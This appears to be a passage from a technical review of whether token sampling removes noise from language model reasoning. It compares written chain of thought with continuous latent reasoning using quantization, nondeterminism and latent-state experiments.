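Suppose the attractor restores the state completely after each step, and the memory fails when the noise in one step pushes the state past the boundary. If the boundary is three standard deviations away, the expected time to failure is about 740 steps. At four it is about 32,000, at five about 3.5 million, and at six about a billion. Halving the noise, which moves the boundary from three standard deviations to six, therefore makes the memory last more than a million times as long. A continuous value with a gain of 1 benefits much less, because its typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps.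 Keeping it equally accurate over a million times as many steps requires reducing the noise by a factor of a thousand.

Biological memory models show the same pattern. Miller (2013), in *Stabilization of Memory States by Stochastic Facilitating Synapses*, notes that the average time before noise flips a small circuit of neurons out of its memory state grows exponentially with the number of equivalent neurons. *The Stability of a Stochastic CaMKII Switch*, a study of a molecular memory, found a constant chance of a flip per unit of time. A memory with such a constant chance and an expected lifetime of a billion steps has about a 0.1 percent chance of failing in its first million.

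Storing more bits makes failure more likely. If a hidden state held 4,096 independent bits, each five standard deviations from its boundary, the first flip would come after about 850 steps on average. At six standard deviations, it would come after about 250,000. The margins also have to fit within the bounded state space, and the noise has to be small, because a single bit with a margin of one standard deviation lasts about six steps.

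### Colours in human memory

Like a repeater, an attractor distorts intermediate values. In *Error-correcting dynamics in visual working memory*, Panichello, DePasquale and colleagues (2019) found signs of this trade-off in people and monkeys. They showed 90 people one or three coloured squares, waited one or seven seconds, and asked them to reproduce one of the colours on a continuous scale. Two monkeys did a similar task with shorter delays.

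The experimenters drew the colours evenly from the colour circle, but the answers clustered around certain colours, and in people the clustering was stronger after the longer delay. Panichello and colleagues fitted a model in which a remembered colour both wanders at random and drifts towards a few attractors. It explained the answers better than a model with random wandering alone. Memories of colours near an attractor were more precise and lost accuracy more slowly. When people had to remember more colours, both the wandering and the drift became stronger, as one would expect if the drift compensates for noise.

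In simulations with the fitted model, attractors increase the average error at first, because they pull colours away from their true values, but reduce it after about 17 seconds. The experiments only tested delays of up to seven seconds, so this crossover is an extrapolation. It resembles the earlier trade-off over how often to restore a signal.

The distortion is smaller if the attractors lie where the data usually are. In simulations where half of the colours were close to an attractor, attractors reduced the error at every delay. In another experiment, Panichello and colleagues showed 120 people four groups of colours more often than the rest, and the participants developed attractors at those colours during the session. They were no better than chance at telling whether some colours had been more common. A network could similarly learn stable states suited to its task, and these might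 lose less of the information it needs than a vocabulary designed for human communication.

Simple attractor models do not explain all human memory errors. People remember the orientation of vertical and horizontal lines most precisely, yet their memories of other orientations are biased away from vertical and horizontal. *Sensory-memory interactions via modular structure explain errors in visual working memory* reports that two prominent types of simple attractor model failed to reproduce this pattern. Human memory therefore illustrates the trade-off, but it is weak evidence that discrete attractors are the general solution.

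### Chain of thought and latent thought without noise

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Xu and Sato (2025) compared what chain-of-thought models and latent reasoning models can compute in a given number of steps. Their latent models include looped transformers and models with continuous thoughts.

The main difference is parallelism. Zhu and colleagues found this advantage in searching a network, and it also applies to calculations in general. Adding 64 numbers in pairs takes 63 additions, but only six rounds if all the additions in a round happen at once. A chain of thought writes down one result at a time, so its number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the whole calculation. A latent model can compute a full round in one iteration, so its number of iterations depends only on the depth of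 the calculation, which is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations.

Xu and Sato compared latent models with chain of thought using a class of problems called $\mathsf{TC}^k$. A problem is in $\mathsf{TC}^k$ if circuits of threshold gates can solve it for inputs of size $n$ with at most polynomially many gates in $n$ and a depth on the order of $(\log n)^k$. Latent models with about $(\log n)^k$ iterations can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^k$, while a chain of thought with as many steps can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists usually assume, latent models are strictly more powerful at that number of steps.

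Small trained models showed a similar pattern. For latent reasoning, Xu and Sato tested only looped transformers, because they found them easier to train than continuous thoughts. On a task that combines a sequence of 64 operations into one, the looped model reached 100 percent accuracy with six loops, while chain of thought scored below 1 percent with 16 steps and 100 percent with 32. On arithmetic expressions, the looped model scored 99.4 percent with four loops, and chain of thought scored 82.5 percent with 64 steps. Chain of thought did slightly better on the edit distance between two strings, scoring 94.8 percent with 64 steps, compared with 90.7 percent for the looped model with eight loops.

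Chain of thought has an advantage on problems that benefit from randomness. For example, a program can estimate how many solutions a logical formula has by trying random candidates and counting how many work. A model that samples its tokens can do this in its trace, whereas the latent models in the comparison reason deterministically and sample only their output. Xu and Sato proved that, under another standard assumption, some counting and sampling problems are feasible for chain of thought but not for latent thought. This advantage comes from random sampling, and tokens have it whether or not they correct errors. A latent model with a source of random numbers could presumably use the same methods.

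The comparison doesn't cover accumulated error, because its models have no unpredictable errors. They store each number with a limited number of bits and round after every operation, but the rounding is always the same, and the weights in the proofs are chosen to work with it. One component of the proofs also corrects errors. Its first layer computes values that may be off by as much as a third, and its second layer turns them into exact zeros and ones. In theory, latent thought also keeps an advantage when each number has only a constant number of bits, because its power comes from handling many values at once rather than from the ever finer digits of Siegelmann and Sontag's counter.

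Noise could still change the comparison in either direction. If latent reasoning needs fewer iterations, errors have fewer chances to grow. With a gain of 1.05 and unit noise per iteration, the error variance is about 12 after eight iterations and about 5,000 after 64. But a hidden state that holds many intermediate results has to keep them all separate, and the theory allows it to become wider as problems get larger. Which effect is stronger depends on the gains and margins that training produces, which can't be determined from a proof that suitable weights exist.

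## Does writing a token remove noise from a language model's reasoning?

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show what happens to errors in the models people use. In those models, choosing a token erases small errors from the vector that starts the next forward pass. But it doesn't remove errors from the KV cache, and random sampling lets some errors affect which token is chosen.

### One error, one step

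Suppose an error adds a small vector $\delta$ to the last hidden state, $h$. The model scores each token $i$ by multiplying $h$ with a vector $w_i$ that belongs to that token, so the error changes the gap between the scores of tokens $i$ and $j$ by

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot\delta$$

The part of $\delta$ at right angles to $w_i - w_j$ does not change this gap. In the earlier example, an error reduced the gap between the two leading tokens from 2 to 1.7, but a program that always takes the most likely token would still start the next pass from exactly the same vector as without the error.

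With sampling, however, the error can change which token is written even though it never changes which token the model ranks first. Reducing the gap from 2 to 1.7 lowers the first token's probability from 88.1 to 84.6 percent. The program in effect draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes the first token if the number is below that probability, so the error changes the token when the number falls between 0.846 and 0.881, or 3.5 percent of the time. Over many similar steps, the second token appears 15 percent of the time instead of 12. Audio engineers use this effect on purpose when they add random noise, called dither, before rounding a signal, so that details smaller than a rounding step survive on average.

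### The path through the cache

Suppose an error enters at layer 5 of Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers. The model then stores slightly wrong results for this position from layer 6 upwards, and they stay wrong however many tokens it writes afterwards. When a later position reads the faulty entry at layer 6, the error affects the output of layer 6 at that position, and then what the model stores there at layer 7. Each time the error moves to a new position, it also moves up at least one layer, and it can never move down. It can therefore cross at most 94 layers before reaching the top, where choosing a token either removes the error or turns it into a different token.

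Continuous thoughts remove this limit because the model feeds its last hidden state back into its first layer. After 100 steps, an error may have passed through 9,400 layers.

A longer trace gives each new position more faulty entries to read, but this need not raise the largest possible error. Attention takes a weighted average of the entries, so with fixed weights the error in the average cannot exceed the largest error in any entry. Errors can also change the weights, but if no attention score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, no weight changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$, however many entries there are. So as long as the tokens stay the same and each operation adds only a limited error, the upper bound on cached errors depends on the depth of the model and not on the length of the trace. This bound may be very high, though, and typical errors can still rise towards it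 as the trace grows.

Engineers test this path whenever they quantize the cache, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. *KVarN* (2026) proposes a way to do this and describes errors that build up across layers and eventually over time. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the method's advantage over an older one grew with the length of the text. *MixKVQ* (2025) also warns that errors too small to matter for one token can add up over thousands, and finds that mathematical reasoning is especially vulnerable. These reports are compatible with the limit on depth, because errors can grow over time while they move up through the layers, and the limit no longer applies once they change a token.

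In practice, the damage depends on how much noise the compression adds. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. With 4 bits per number in the cache, a 32-billion-parameter model scored within 0.1 points of its original average. The loss stayed below one point even on competition problems that took the model more than 10,000 tokens. With 3 bits, the model lost at least two points on average.

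A 4-bit method that worked well on the larger models reduced the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 63 percent to 6, because a few extremely large values in that model's cache made the rounding very coarse. A different 4-bit method lowered the same model's score by less than two points. With the first method, the model's reasoning failed even though every token still supplied an exact vector to the next pass.

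### Theorems about the margin

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) prove formal versions of the error-correction argument in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They call a disturbance sub-decisional if it leaves the highest-scoring token unchanged, and they prove that a chain of thought with only sub-decisional disturbances contains exactly the same tokens as one without any. The first token is the same, so the second step starts from the same text, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

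This follows almost by definition, because the theorem assumes that no disturbance changes a choice. It does not show that real errors stay below the margin. The proof also adds noise only to the scores and treats everything before them as an exact function of the text, so it leaves out noise in the cache. It covers only models that always take the top token.

Another theorem connects the margin to the model's confidence. If the top token has probability $p$, the runner-up can have at most $1-p$. The softmax makes the ratio of the two probabilities equal to $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the decision margin, so

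$$\Delta \ge \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A top probability of 0.99 guarantees a margin of at least about 4.6, and one of 0.6 guarantees at least about 0.4. Zou and colleagues use these figures to illustrate why written reasoning resists noise and latent reasoning does not. But 0.4 is only the smallest margin possible at a top probability of 0.6. If the other 40 percent is spread evenly over 40 tokens, each has 1 percent and the margin is about 4.1. When the top probability is below one half, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing. In the arithmetic problem they plotted, the latent model's top probabilities were mostly in this range, between 0.2 and 0.5.

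It is also unclear why the margin should matter during latent steps. In these steps the model doesn't choose a token but passes on the whole hidden state, so an error reaches the next step whether the margin is large or small.

Even a highly confident model will sometimes sample a token other than its first choice. If the first choice has a probability of 0.99 at every step, this will happen about ten times in a thousand tokens, even without noise. Many of those alternatives may be harmless, but the theorem gives no information about them.

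Zou and colleagues state that the expected squared error in latent reasoning follows the earlier growth formula for a repeated gain. But their gain is the largest factor by which one step can stretch any difference between two states, and most differences may stretch much less. Their proof therefore establishes only an upper limit on the error, although they state the theorem as an equality. An upper limit cannot show that latent reasoning must break down, and with a gain below 1 even this limit levels off.

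The same paper's proof that latent reasoning explores well assumes that hidden states settle towards a fixed point or a bounded region. Zou and colleagues support this assumption with plots in which six successive latent thoughts move closer together. If neighbouring states settle towards the same point, the difference between them shrinks (a gain below 1), so the main risk is lost information rather than growing noise.

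### Injecting noise into GPT-2

Zou and colleagues also tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, using two versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. One wrote out its reasoning, and the other, trained with Coconut's method, used six continuous thoughts. As the injected noise increased, the text version's accuracy stayed flat and then fell sharply, while the continuous-thought version's accuracy declined from the lowest noise levels onwards.

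Both versions received the same kind of noise in the last hidden state. The text version immediately chose a token, so the noise never passed through a layer or entered the cache. The latent version used the noisy state as its next input, so the noise went through every layer. This is a clean test of the rounding step because only the text version rounded the noisy state to a token.

The test favours text as a measure of overall robustness, because real errors arise in every layer and some reach the text model's cache, where choosing a token cannot remove them. A fairer comparison would add noise at every layer of both models. However, the test was harder on text in one respect, because it probably added noise to the text version about four times as often. Written solutions to these problems average about 25 tokens, while the latent version takes six steps.

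Six steps are also too few to show how errors grow. With a noise variance of 1 per step, the growth formula gives a total of 3.8 at a gain of 0.9, 6 at a gain of 1, and 7.8 at a gain of 1.05. After 100 steps, the same gains give very different totals. The experiment shows that a latent model passes noise on, but not whether the errors eventually level off or grow exponentially.

Zou and colleagues attribute the latent version's gradual decline to a margin close to zero. Their own formula for accuracy does not support this explanation. It is

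$$A(\sigma) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{C}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $C$ measures how much the noise grows on its way to the answer. With a margin of exactly zero, this equals one half at every noise level. With any positive margin, it predicts a flat stretch followed by a fall for latent reasoning as well, only with an earlier fall if $C$ is large. The decline may be gradual because different problems have different margins, so a few more of them fail at each noise level.

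The latent version did better on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. Zou and colleagues suggest that such tasks tolerate imprecise states, whereas arithmetic requires an exact number. That is plausible, but guessing could also explain the difference. Their sample puzzle asks which of two categories a creature belongs to, so a random guess would be right half the time, while a random guess at an arithmetic answer is almost always wrong.

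### The same model, run twice

Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic provides a test that needs no artificial noise. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation in language model output to how servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects how its programs split up their sums. The same request therefore produces slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

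Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". By the end of 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. When the company used programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests are processed together, all 1,000 answers were identical.

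So for 102 tokens in a row, no rounding differences, including any stored in the cache, changed which token was chosen. Then two continuations were so close in probability that rounding determined which one was chosen. Both were correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured this systematically. They ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, again always taking the most likely token. They also compared three number formats. BF16, which is in common use, stores 7 bits for the digits of each number, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

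| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the 12 outputs differed | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of the first difference | token 65 | token 395 | token 1,826 |
| Typical spread in output length | 2,774 tokens | 2,090 tokens | 139 tokens |
| Spread in accuracy (standard deviation) | 1.0 points | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |

The positions mark where any one of the 12 runs first differed from the others, so two particular runs would usually agree for longer. In BF16, rounding typically moved the leading token's probability by about 0.4 percentage points. That is enough to change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied, as they often are in reasoning models. In one example, one run gave "know" 49.8 percent and "have" 43.9 percent, while another gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent.

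FP16 rounds eight times more finely than BF16, and across the five benchmarks the first difference came roughly five to nine times later for this model. This is about what one would expect if a small share of choices are close to a tie, because an eighth of the noise can then change about an eighth as many choices. A telephone repeater gains far more from quieter lines, because its standard values are always the same distance apart. FP32 rounds thousands of times more finely than FP16, and it made differences rare, but less rare than a proportional reduction would predict.

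Once a token has changed, the size of the original error no longer matters. The spread in accuracy on MATH500 is about the same for BF16 and FP16, even though the FP16 runs went six times as long before diverging. Discretization removes nearly all small errors, but the few that remain change a token, and the rest of the trace continues from it. A continuous state would carry every error forward, but none would have to grow if the gain were below 1.

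On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 points, or nearly three problems. Its output length varied by about 9,200 tokens. These figures measure variation between set-ups, not whether noise makes results worse on average. When Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens at random and averaged over 64 attempts per problem, accuracy on AIME'24 varied by less than one point between set-ups, and BF16 was no less stable than FP32. They also note that many changed tokens, such as "that" in place of "the", do not affect the answer.

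### Models with coarser weights

Quantizing a model's weights creates larger errors than changing the order of addition does. These errors also more closely resemble flaws in training, because they are the same on every run. Liu and colleagues found that the best method with 4-bit weights lowered the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 1.4 points and that of a 32-billion-parameter model by 0.8. With 3-bit weights, the losses were at least 10.7 and 3.2 points. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding steps' size, so the losses grew faster than the noise.

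That resembles the noise-injection experiment, where the performance of text reasoning stayed flat and then fell sharply, but it is weak evidence that tokens help. Mild quantization also does little harm on tasks that need little reasoning, and none of these studies quantized a latent reasoning model for comparison.

If errors build up along a trace, accuracy should fall more on longer tasks. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) found that quantization caused larger losses on reasoning tasks than on general ones, and they suggest that small disturbances compound over many steps. When Qwen3-4B was quantized to 3 bits with AWQ, its accuracy fell from 94 to 89 percent on GSM8K and from 77 to 20 percent on AIME25, another set of 30 competition problems. Before quantization, its traces averaged about 1,100 tokens on GSM8K and 21,300 on AIME25.

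If each token had the same small chance of ruining an otherwise correct answer, the loss on GSM8K would predict a score of about 28 percent on AIME25, fairly close to the actual 20. But with HQQ, another 3-bit method, the model lost only one point on GSM8K, which predicts about 63 percent on AIME25, and it scored 27. The samples are small, so these predictions are rough. Competition problems are both longer and harder, and a weakened model may fail on them because it can no longer find the right idea. We therefore can't tell from these scores how much of the drop comes from length and how much from difficulty.

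A better method is to give the original and the quantized model the same text and compare their probabilities for the next token. Any difference then comes from a single step and the cache, not from earlier differences in what the models wrote. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues made this comparison in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a 3-bit version of it. The difference tended to be larger where the original model was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.92. It was especially large at words that open a new line of thought, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and smallest at mathematical symbols and formatting.

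This fits the theory of decision margins well. Noise barely affects the model's confident choices, including most of those in written calculation, and matters most where several continuations are plausible. Even so, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 86 to 47 percent, and the average trace grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

Lotfi and colleagues then used a language model to sort the wrong answers by cause. Cases where the tested model had reached the right answer but failed to commit to it rose from 19 to 139. This may overstate how often the model had really solved the problem, because a trace more than four times as long has more chances to include the right answer by luck. Other errors also rose, from 53 to 126, so failure to commit was not the only problem.

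An experiment by Lotfi and colleagues gives stronger evidence that these uncertain choices matter. They lowered the scores of 50 words that express doubt or a change of direction, which removed up to 58 percent of the failures to commit and raised the 3-bit model's accuracy by up to 14 points. Lowering the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Lowering the scores of the tokens that quantization had affected least made traces up to 41 percent longer and less accurate.

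These models sampled their tokens at random, so errors too small to change the most likely token could still change how often each word appeared in the trace. Suppose quantization raises the probability of "Wait" from 10 to 13 percent at each of 100 uncertain positions. The trace will then contain three more changes of direction on average, even if "Wait" is never the most likely token. Sampling cannot be the only cause of longer traces, because Lian and colleagues found them even when they always took the most likely token. Under 3-bit quantization, Qwen3-4B's traces grew by an average of 25 to 292 percent, depending on the method, with more intermediate steps and repetition.

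## Do models that reason in continuous states lose accuracy over more steps?

The noise-injection experiment showed that a latent reasoning model passes on artificial noise. The model also makes its own errors. If these build up, its accuracy should fall as it takes more continuous steps, and faster than the accuracy of written reasoning over the same number of steps. Few experiments have tested this. Defenders of tokens can most easily point to Coconut's weak arithmetic, but that result comes from comparing different tasks rather than different numbers of steps.

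### Training Coconut in stages

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* describes how Hao and colleagues switched GPT-2 to continuous thoughts in stages. They first trained it on problems with written solutions. In each stage after that, they replaced one more written step with continuous thoughts, starting with the first step. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, they replaced each step with two thoughts. After three such stages, a final stage removed any remaining text, so the model went from the question through six thoughts to the answer. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, they replaced each step with one thought. The longest puzzles have six steps, so the model again ended up with six thoughts.

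Suppose a written solution goes "3 × 4 = 12", "12 + 5 = 17", "17 × 2 = 34". In the first stage after ordinary training, the model reads the question, produces two continuous thoughts in place of the first step, and then has to write the second and third steps. Training scores only the text that follows the thoughts, so the thoughts don't have to contain the number 12 in any particular form as long as they help the model write that text. Once all the written steps have been removed, training scores only the answer.

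Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with several other versions of GPT-2. One replaced Coconut's thoughts with "pause" tokens. These give the model extra positions to compute in, but they are the same for every problem and don't feed any hidden state back.

| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
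| Same stages, with no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Zou and colleagues say that accumulated noise directly explains Coconut's deficit on GSM8K. But Coconut takes six thoughts on both tasks, so the number of steps can't explain why it does worse on one and better on the other. Their explanation then depends on their suggestion that arithmetic tolerates less imprecision, a difference nobody has measured.

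The ProsQA result is also weaker evidence for continuous reasoning than it looks. GPT-2 scored 95.5 percent after the staged training even without continuous thoughts, so the stages account for nearly all of the advantage over written reasoning. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of Coconut. When they removed its thoughts at test time, its ProsQA score fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent. If the model doesn't need its thoughts, its success doesn't show that continuous states survive noise on this task.

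Continuous thoughts help on GSM8K. Coconut beat the pause-token version by 10 points, and Aswal and colleagues found a similar gap of 9 points. Accuracy also rose steadily when Hao and colleagues went from zero to one to two thoughts per written step. However, they trained a separate model for each setting, so this doesn't show what happens when one model reasons for more steps.

In Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, Hao suggests other reasons for the weak arithmetic. He suspects that Coconut would have done better if it had learned latent reasoning from the start instead of beginning as a standard pretrained model, and he thinks the fixed limit on its number of thoughts may have held it back.

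### Three matrices, then four

*Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning*, an anonymous conference submission, varies the number of reasoning steps by having models multiply three or four two-by-two matrices of small integers. Each additional matrix requires another multiplication that uses the previous result. The dataset had 400,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems.

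Besides Coconut, the paper tested CODI, another method with continuous thoughts. In CODI, one model learns two roles. As the teacher it writes out its reasoning, and as the student it takes a fixed number of continuous thoughts instead. Training pushes the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's. A further method, Distill, uses the same kind of push, but its student goes straight from the question to the answer. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters:

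| Method | Continuous thoughts | Three matrices | Four matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | No | 97.2% | 60.5% |
| CODI | Yes | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Distill | No | 21.8% | 1.0% |
| Coconut | Yes | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Answer only | No | 6.2% | 0.0% |

Written reasoning keeps working on the longer problems and continuous reasoning collapses, as the error-correction argument predicts, but this is weak evidence for the argument because the continuous methods had mostly failed already with three matrices. That problem has only one intermediate result, the product of the first two matrices, so errors have little chance to build up. Coconut did no better than the model that answered immediately, and a score of 5.7 percent could not drop much further on longer problems.

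The comparison with Distill is stronger evidence against the noise explanation. Distill has no continuous thoughts, so no noise can pass from one to the next, yet it scores almost the same as CODI. The same cause probably makes the accuracy of both collapse on four matrices.

The longer problems are also harder at each step, because the numbers grow. In the paper's example with four matrices, the answer includes −6,930. The written version scored 97.2 percent on two multiplications. If its chance of success were the same at every multiplication, it would have scored about 96 percent on three, but it scored 60.5 percent. Some of every method's decline must therefore come from harder arithmetic. With GPT-2, every method except written reasoning scored zero at both lengths, so those results can't show the effect of length.

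The paper attributes this to the training objectives. Coconut removes, in stages, the text that would teach the model its intermediate steps, and CODI gives the student a training signal only at the boundary before the answer. Neither method directly trains the model on what a particular thought should contain.

### Up to 31 operations in six thoughts

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task whose intermediate results are easy to look for inside the model. The model starts with one number and repeatedly updates it:

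$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

Each update multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. The numbers never exceed 49, which avoids one problem with the matrix test. Liang and Pan used CODI's method to train small transformers, usually with three layers and six continuous thoughts, on chains of 2 to 31 updates. They then tried to read the intermediate results from the hidden states.

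With two or three updates, they could find every intermediate result, but with four or more, they could reliably find only the last one or two. The model seemed to compress the calculation instead of doing one step per thought.

The number of thoughts stayed at six while the number of updates grew, so a model with 31 updates had to do several per thought or find a shortcut. The experiment therefore tests how much work fits into a fixed number of continuous steps, and doesn't show how noise affects a longer chain.

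Liang and Pan also found that the result depends on the modulus, which is 50 in the formula. The signs of step-by-step reasoning persisted with many composite moduli but largely vanished with prime moduli, where accuracy also dropped. They attribute this to the fact that updates with a composite modulus often discard information. If the modulus is 50 and the next input is 10, the new number can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, so most of the history no longer matters. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any nonzero input keeps all the possible numbers distinct, so the model has to track the whole history.

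They interpret this as a limit on memory. The result is also compatible with noise, because an update that discards history discards old errors too. If the current number should be 7 but the model has 12, multiplying by 10 gives a remainder of 20 either way. Length alone doesn't determine when this kind of model fails, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model runs out of memory or noise corrupts what it has stored.

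### Starting from correct states

Researchers can measure drift directly by giving a model correct latent states for the first few steps and letting it continue alone. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) did this in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* with LVR, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Before answering, LVR produces a series of continuous states that should represent the relevant part of the image. Each state has a known target because an image encoder can compute it from the correct part of the image.

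Viveiros and colleagues gave LVR the correct states for the first $k$ of seven positions, with $k$ from 0 to 6, and let it generate the rest. They measured how close each generated state was to its target by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The table compares the run in which LVR generated all seven states with predictions it made from correct earlier states. The last column is the difference, which comes from LVR's own earlier errors.

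| Position | All earlier states generated by LVR | All earlier states correct | Loss from earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.507 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.482 | 0.522 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0.539 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.469 | 0.520 | 0.051 |
| 6 | 0.449 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| 7 | 0.430 | 0.478 | 0.048 |

Errors do accumulate, as Viveiros and colleagues conclude, but the effect is small. The first state has a similarity of only 0.484, even though it has no earlier latent states to inherit errors from. At the seventh position, LVR falls 0.570 short of a perfect match when it generates the earlier states itself and 0.522 short when all six are correct. Accumulated error therefore accounts for about 8 percent of the shortfall.

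The loss also stops growing after the fourth position. LVR's similarity falls from 0.488 to 0.430 between positions four and seven, but it falls by about the same amount when every earlier state is correct, so the later targets seem to be harder to predict for some other reason. A gain below 1 should make the error rise and then level off like this, although seven steps are too few to rule out slow growth later.

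LVR should be fairly prone to drift, because its initial training gave it correct states as input. When it runs on its own, it has to continue from flawed states that this training didn't cover. But we can't infer a loss of accuracy from this drift, because LVR barely uses the states. On questions from VisCoT, an image-question dataset that was one of its main sources of training data, LVR got 73 percent right with its own latent states, 77 percent with correct ones, and 78 percent when it skipped them.

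### States that carry no reasoning

The rival explanation for the poor results is that the models never learn to use their latent states for reasoning, so those states hold no intermediate results for noise to destroy. Viveiros and colleagues found signs of this in all four visual reasoning models they tested. For each model and test set, they could replace the latent states with something uninformative, such as zeros, random numbers or states from an unrelated image, with little or no loss of accuracy.

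They suggest that the training data did not require the models to use these states. In most of the data, the states represent a cropped part of an image already in the model's input. To test this, they built a puzzle in which the latent states show something that isn't in the input. The model is given a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation and has to choose the picture that shows a second shape rotated the same way. The correct latent states show the second shape after its rotation.

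After training on this puzzle, another of the four models, LanteRn, scored 86 percent when given correct latent states. It scored 25 percent, the same as guessing among four options, when those states were replaced with zeros. With its own states it scored only 33 percent, and a version with pause tokens scored 34 percent. So better data taught the model to use latent states, but not to produce good ones.

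An October 2026 study gives the clearest evidence that these failures have little to do with whether states are continuous. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, examined two systems that learn from pictures of written solutions. One of them, RoT, trains its continuous states to match the features that an image encoder extracts from such a picture. The other, DLR-SFT, uses codes from a finite codebook. Wei and colleagues kept the question visible, changed the latent states, and measured accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems. They ran the same tests on CALR, their own continuous system:

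| Latent states at the answering stage | RoT (continuous) | DLR-SFT (discrete) | CALR (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 43% | 53% | 64.3% |
| Another problem's | 42% | 53% | 1.4% |
| One fixed set for all problems | 43% | 53% | 1.1% |
| Random | 1% | 52% | 1.7% |
| Deleted | 1% | 51% | 0.8% |

Wei and colleagues found that RoT needs to receive states of a familiar kind, but states from a completely different problem work just as well. If they had only deleted the states, they might have concluded that the model reasons in them. The states seem to act more like a signal to start answering than like a record of a calculation. Their content could be entirely wrong without affecting the answer, so accumulated noise in that content can't be what limits RoT's accuracy.

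DLR-SFT's answers hardly depend on its codes, even though a decoder recovered 53 percent of the correct arithmetic steps from them. Discrete codes did not make the model use its intermediate results, because its training allowed it to answer from the question alone.

CALR's training prevents this by including a separate reader that has to recover the answer and the written solution from the latent states, without access to the question. The resulting model depends heavily on the content of its states, and it still scored 61.9 percent when Wei and colleagues hid the question from the answering stage.

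In a further test, they replaced one block of CALR's states with a block from a problem that had a different first intermediate result but the same final answer, then let the model generate the remaining blocks. If the later blocks continued the calculation, the answer should change to the one that follows from the new intermediate result. This happened in 75 percent of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80 percent in another. Continuous states can therefore carry a particular quantity from one stage of a calculation to the next, at least over a few stages.

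### Removing one thought, or all of them

Coconut and CODI fall somewhere between RoT and CALR. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model in three sizes, from GPT-2 to 4 billion parameters. They set one of the six continuous thoughts to zero and let the model continue. In several models this changed roughly 10 to 20 percent of the answers on GSM8K, and sometimes more. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10 percent.

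Replacing a whole thought with zeros is a far larger disturbance than a small computational error. If 80 percent of answers survive it, small errors in a single thought are unlikely to explain most of the failures. Small errors in every thought could still add up to more damage, especially if they push in the same direction.

Li and colleagues also traced how a change to one step affects later ones. In written reasoning, each step mostly influenced the next. In the latent models, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went from an early thought directly to the last. Later positions can read each thought from the KV cache, so an intermediate result can skip steps and avoid the errors they would have added. The earlier formula for error growth assumes that everything passes through every step, so it describes these models poorly.

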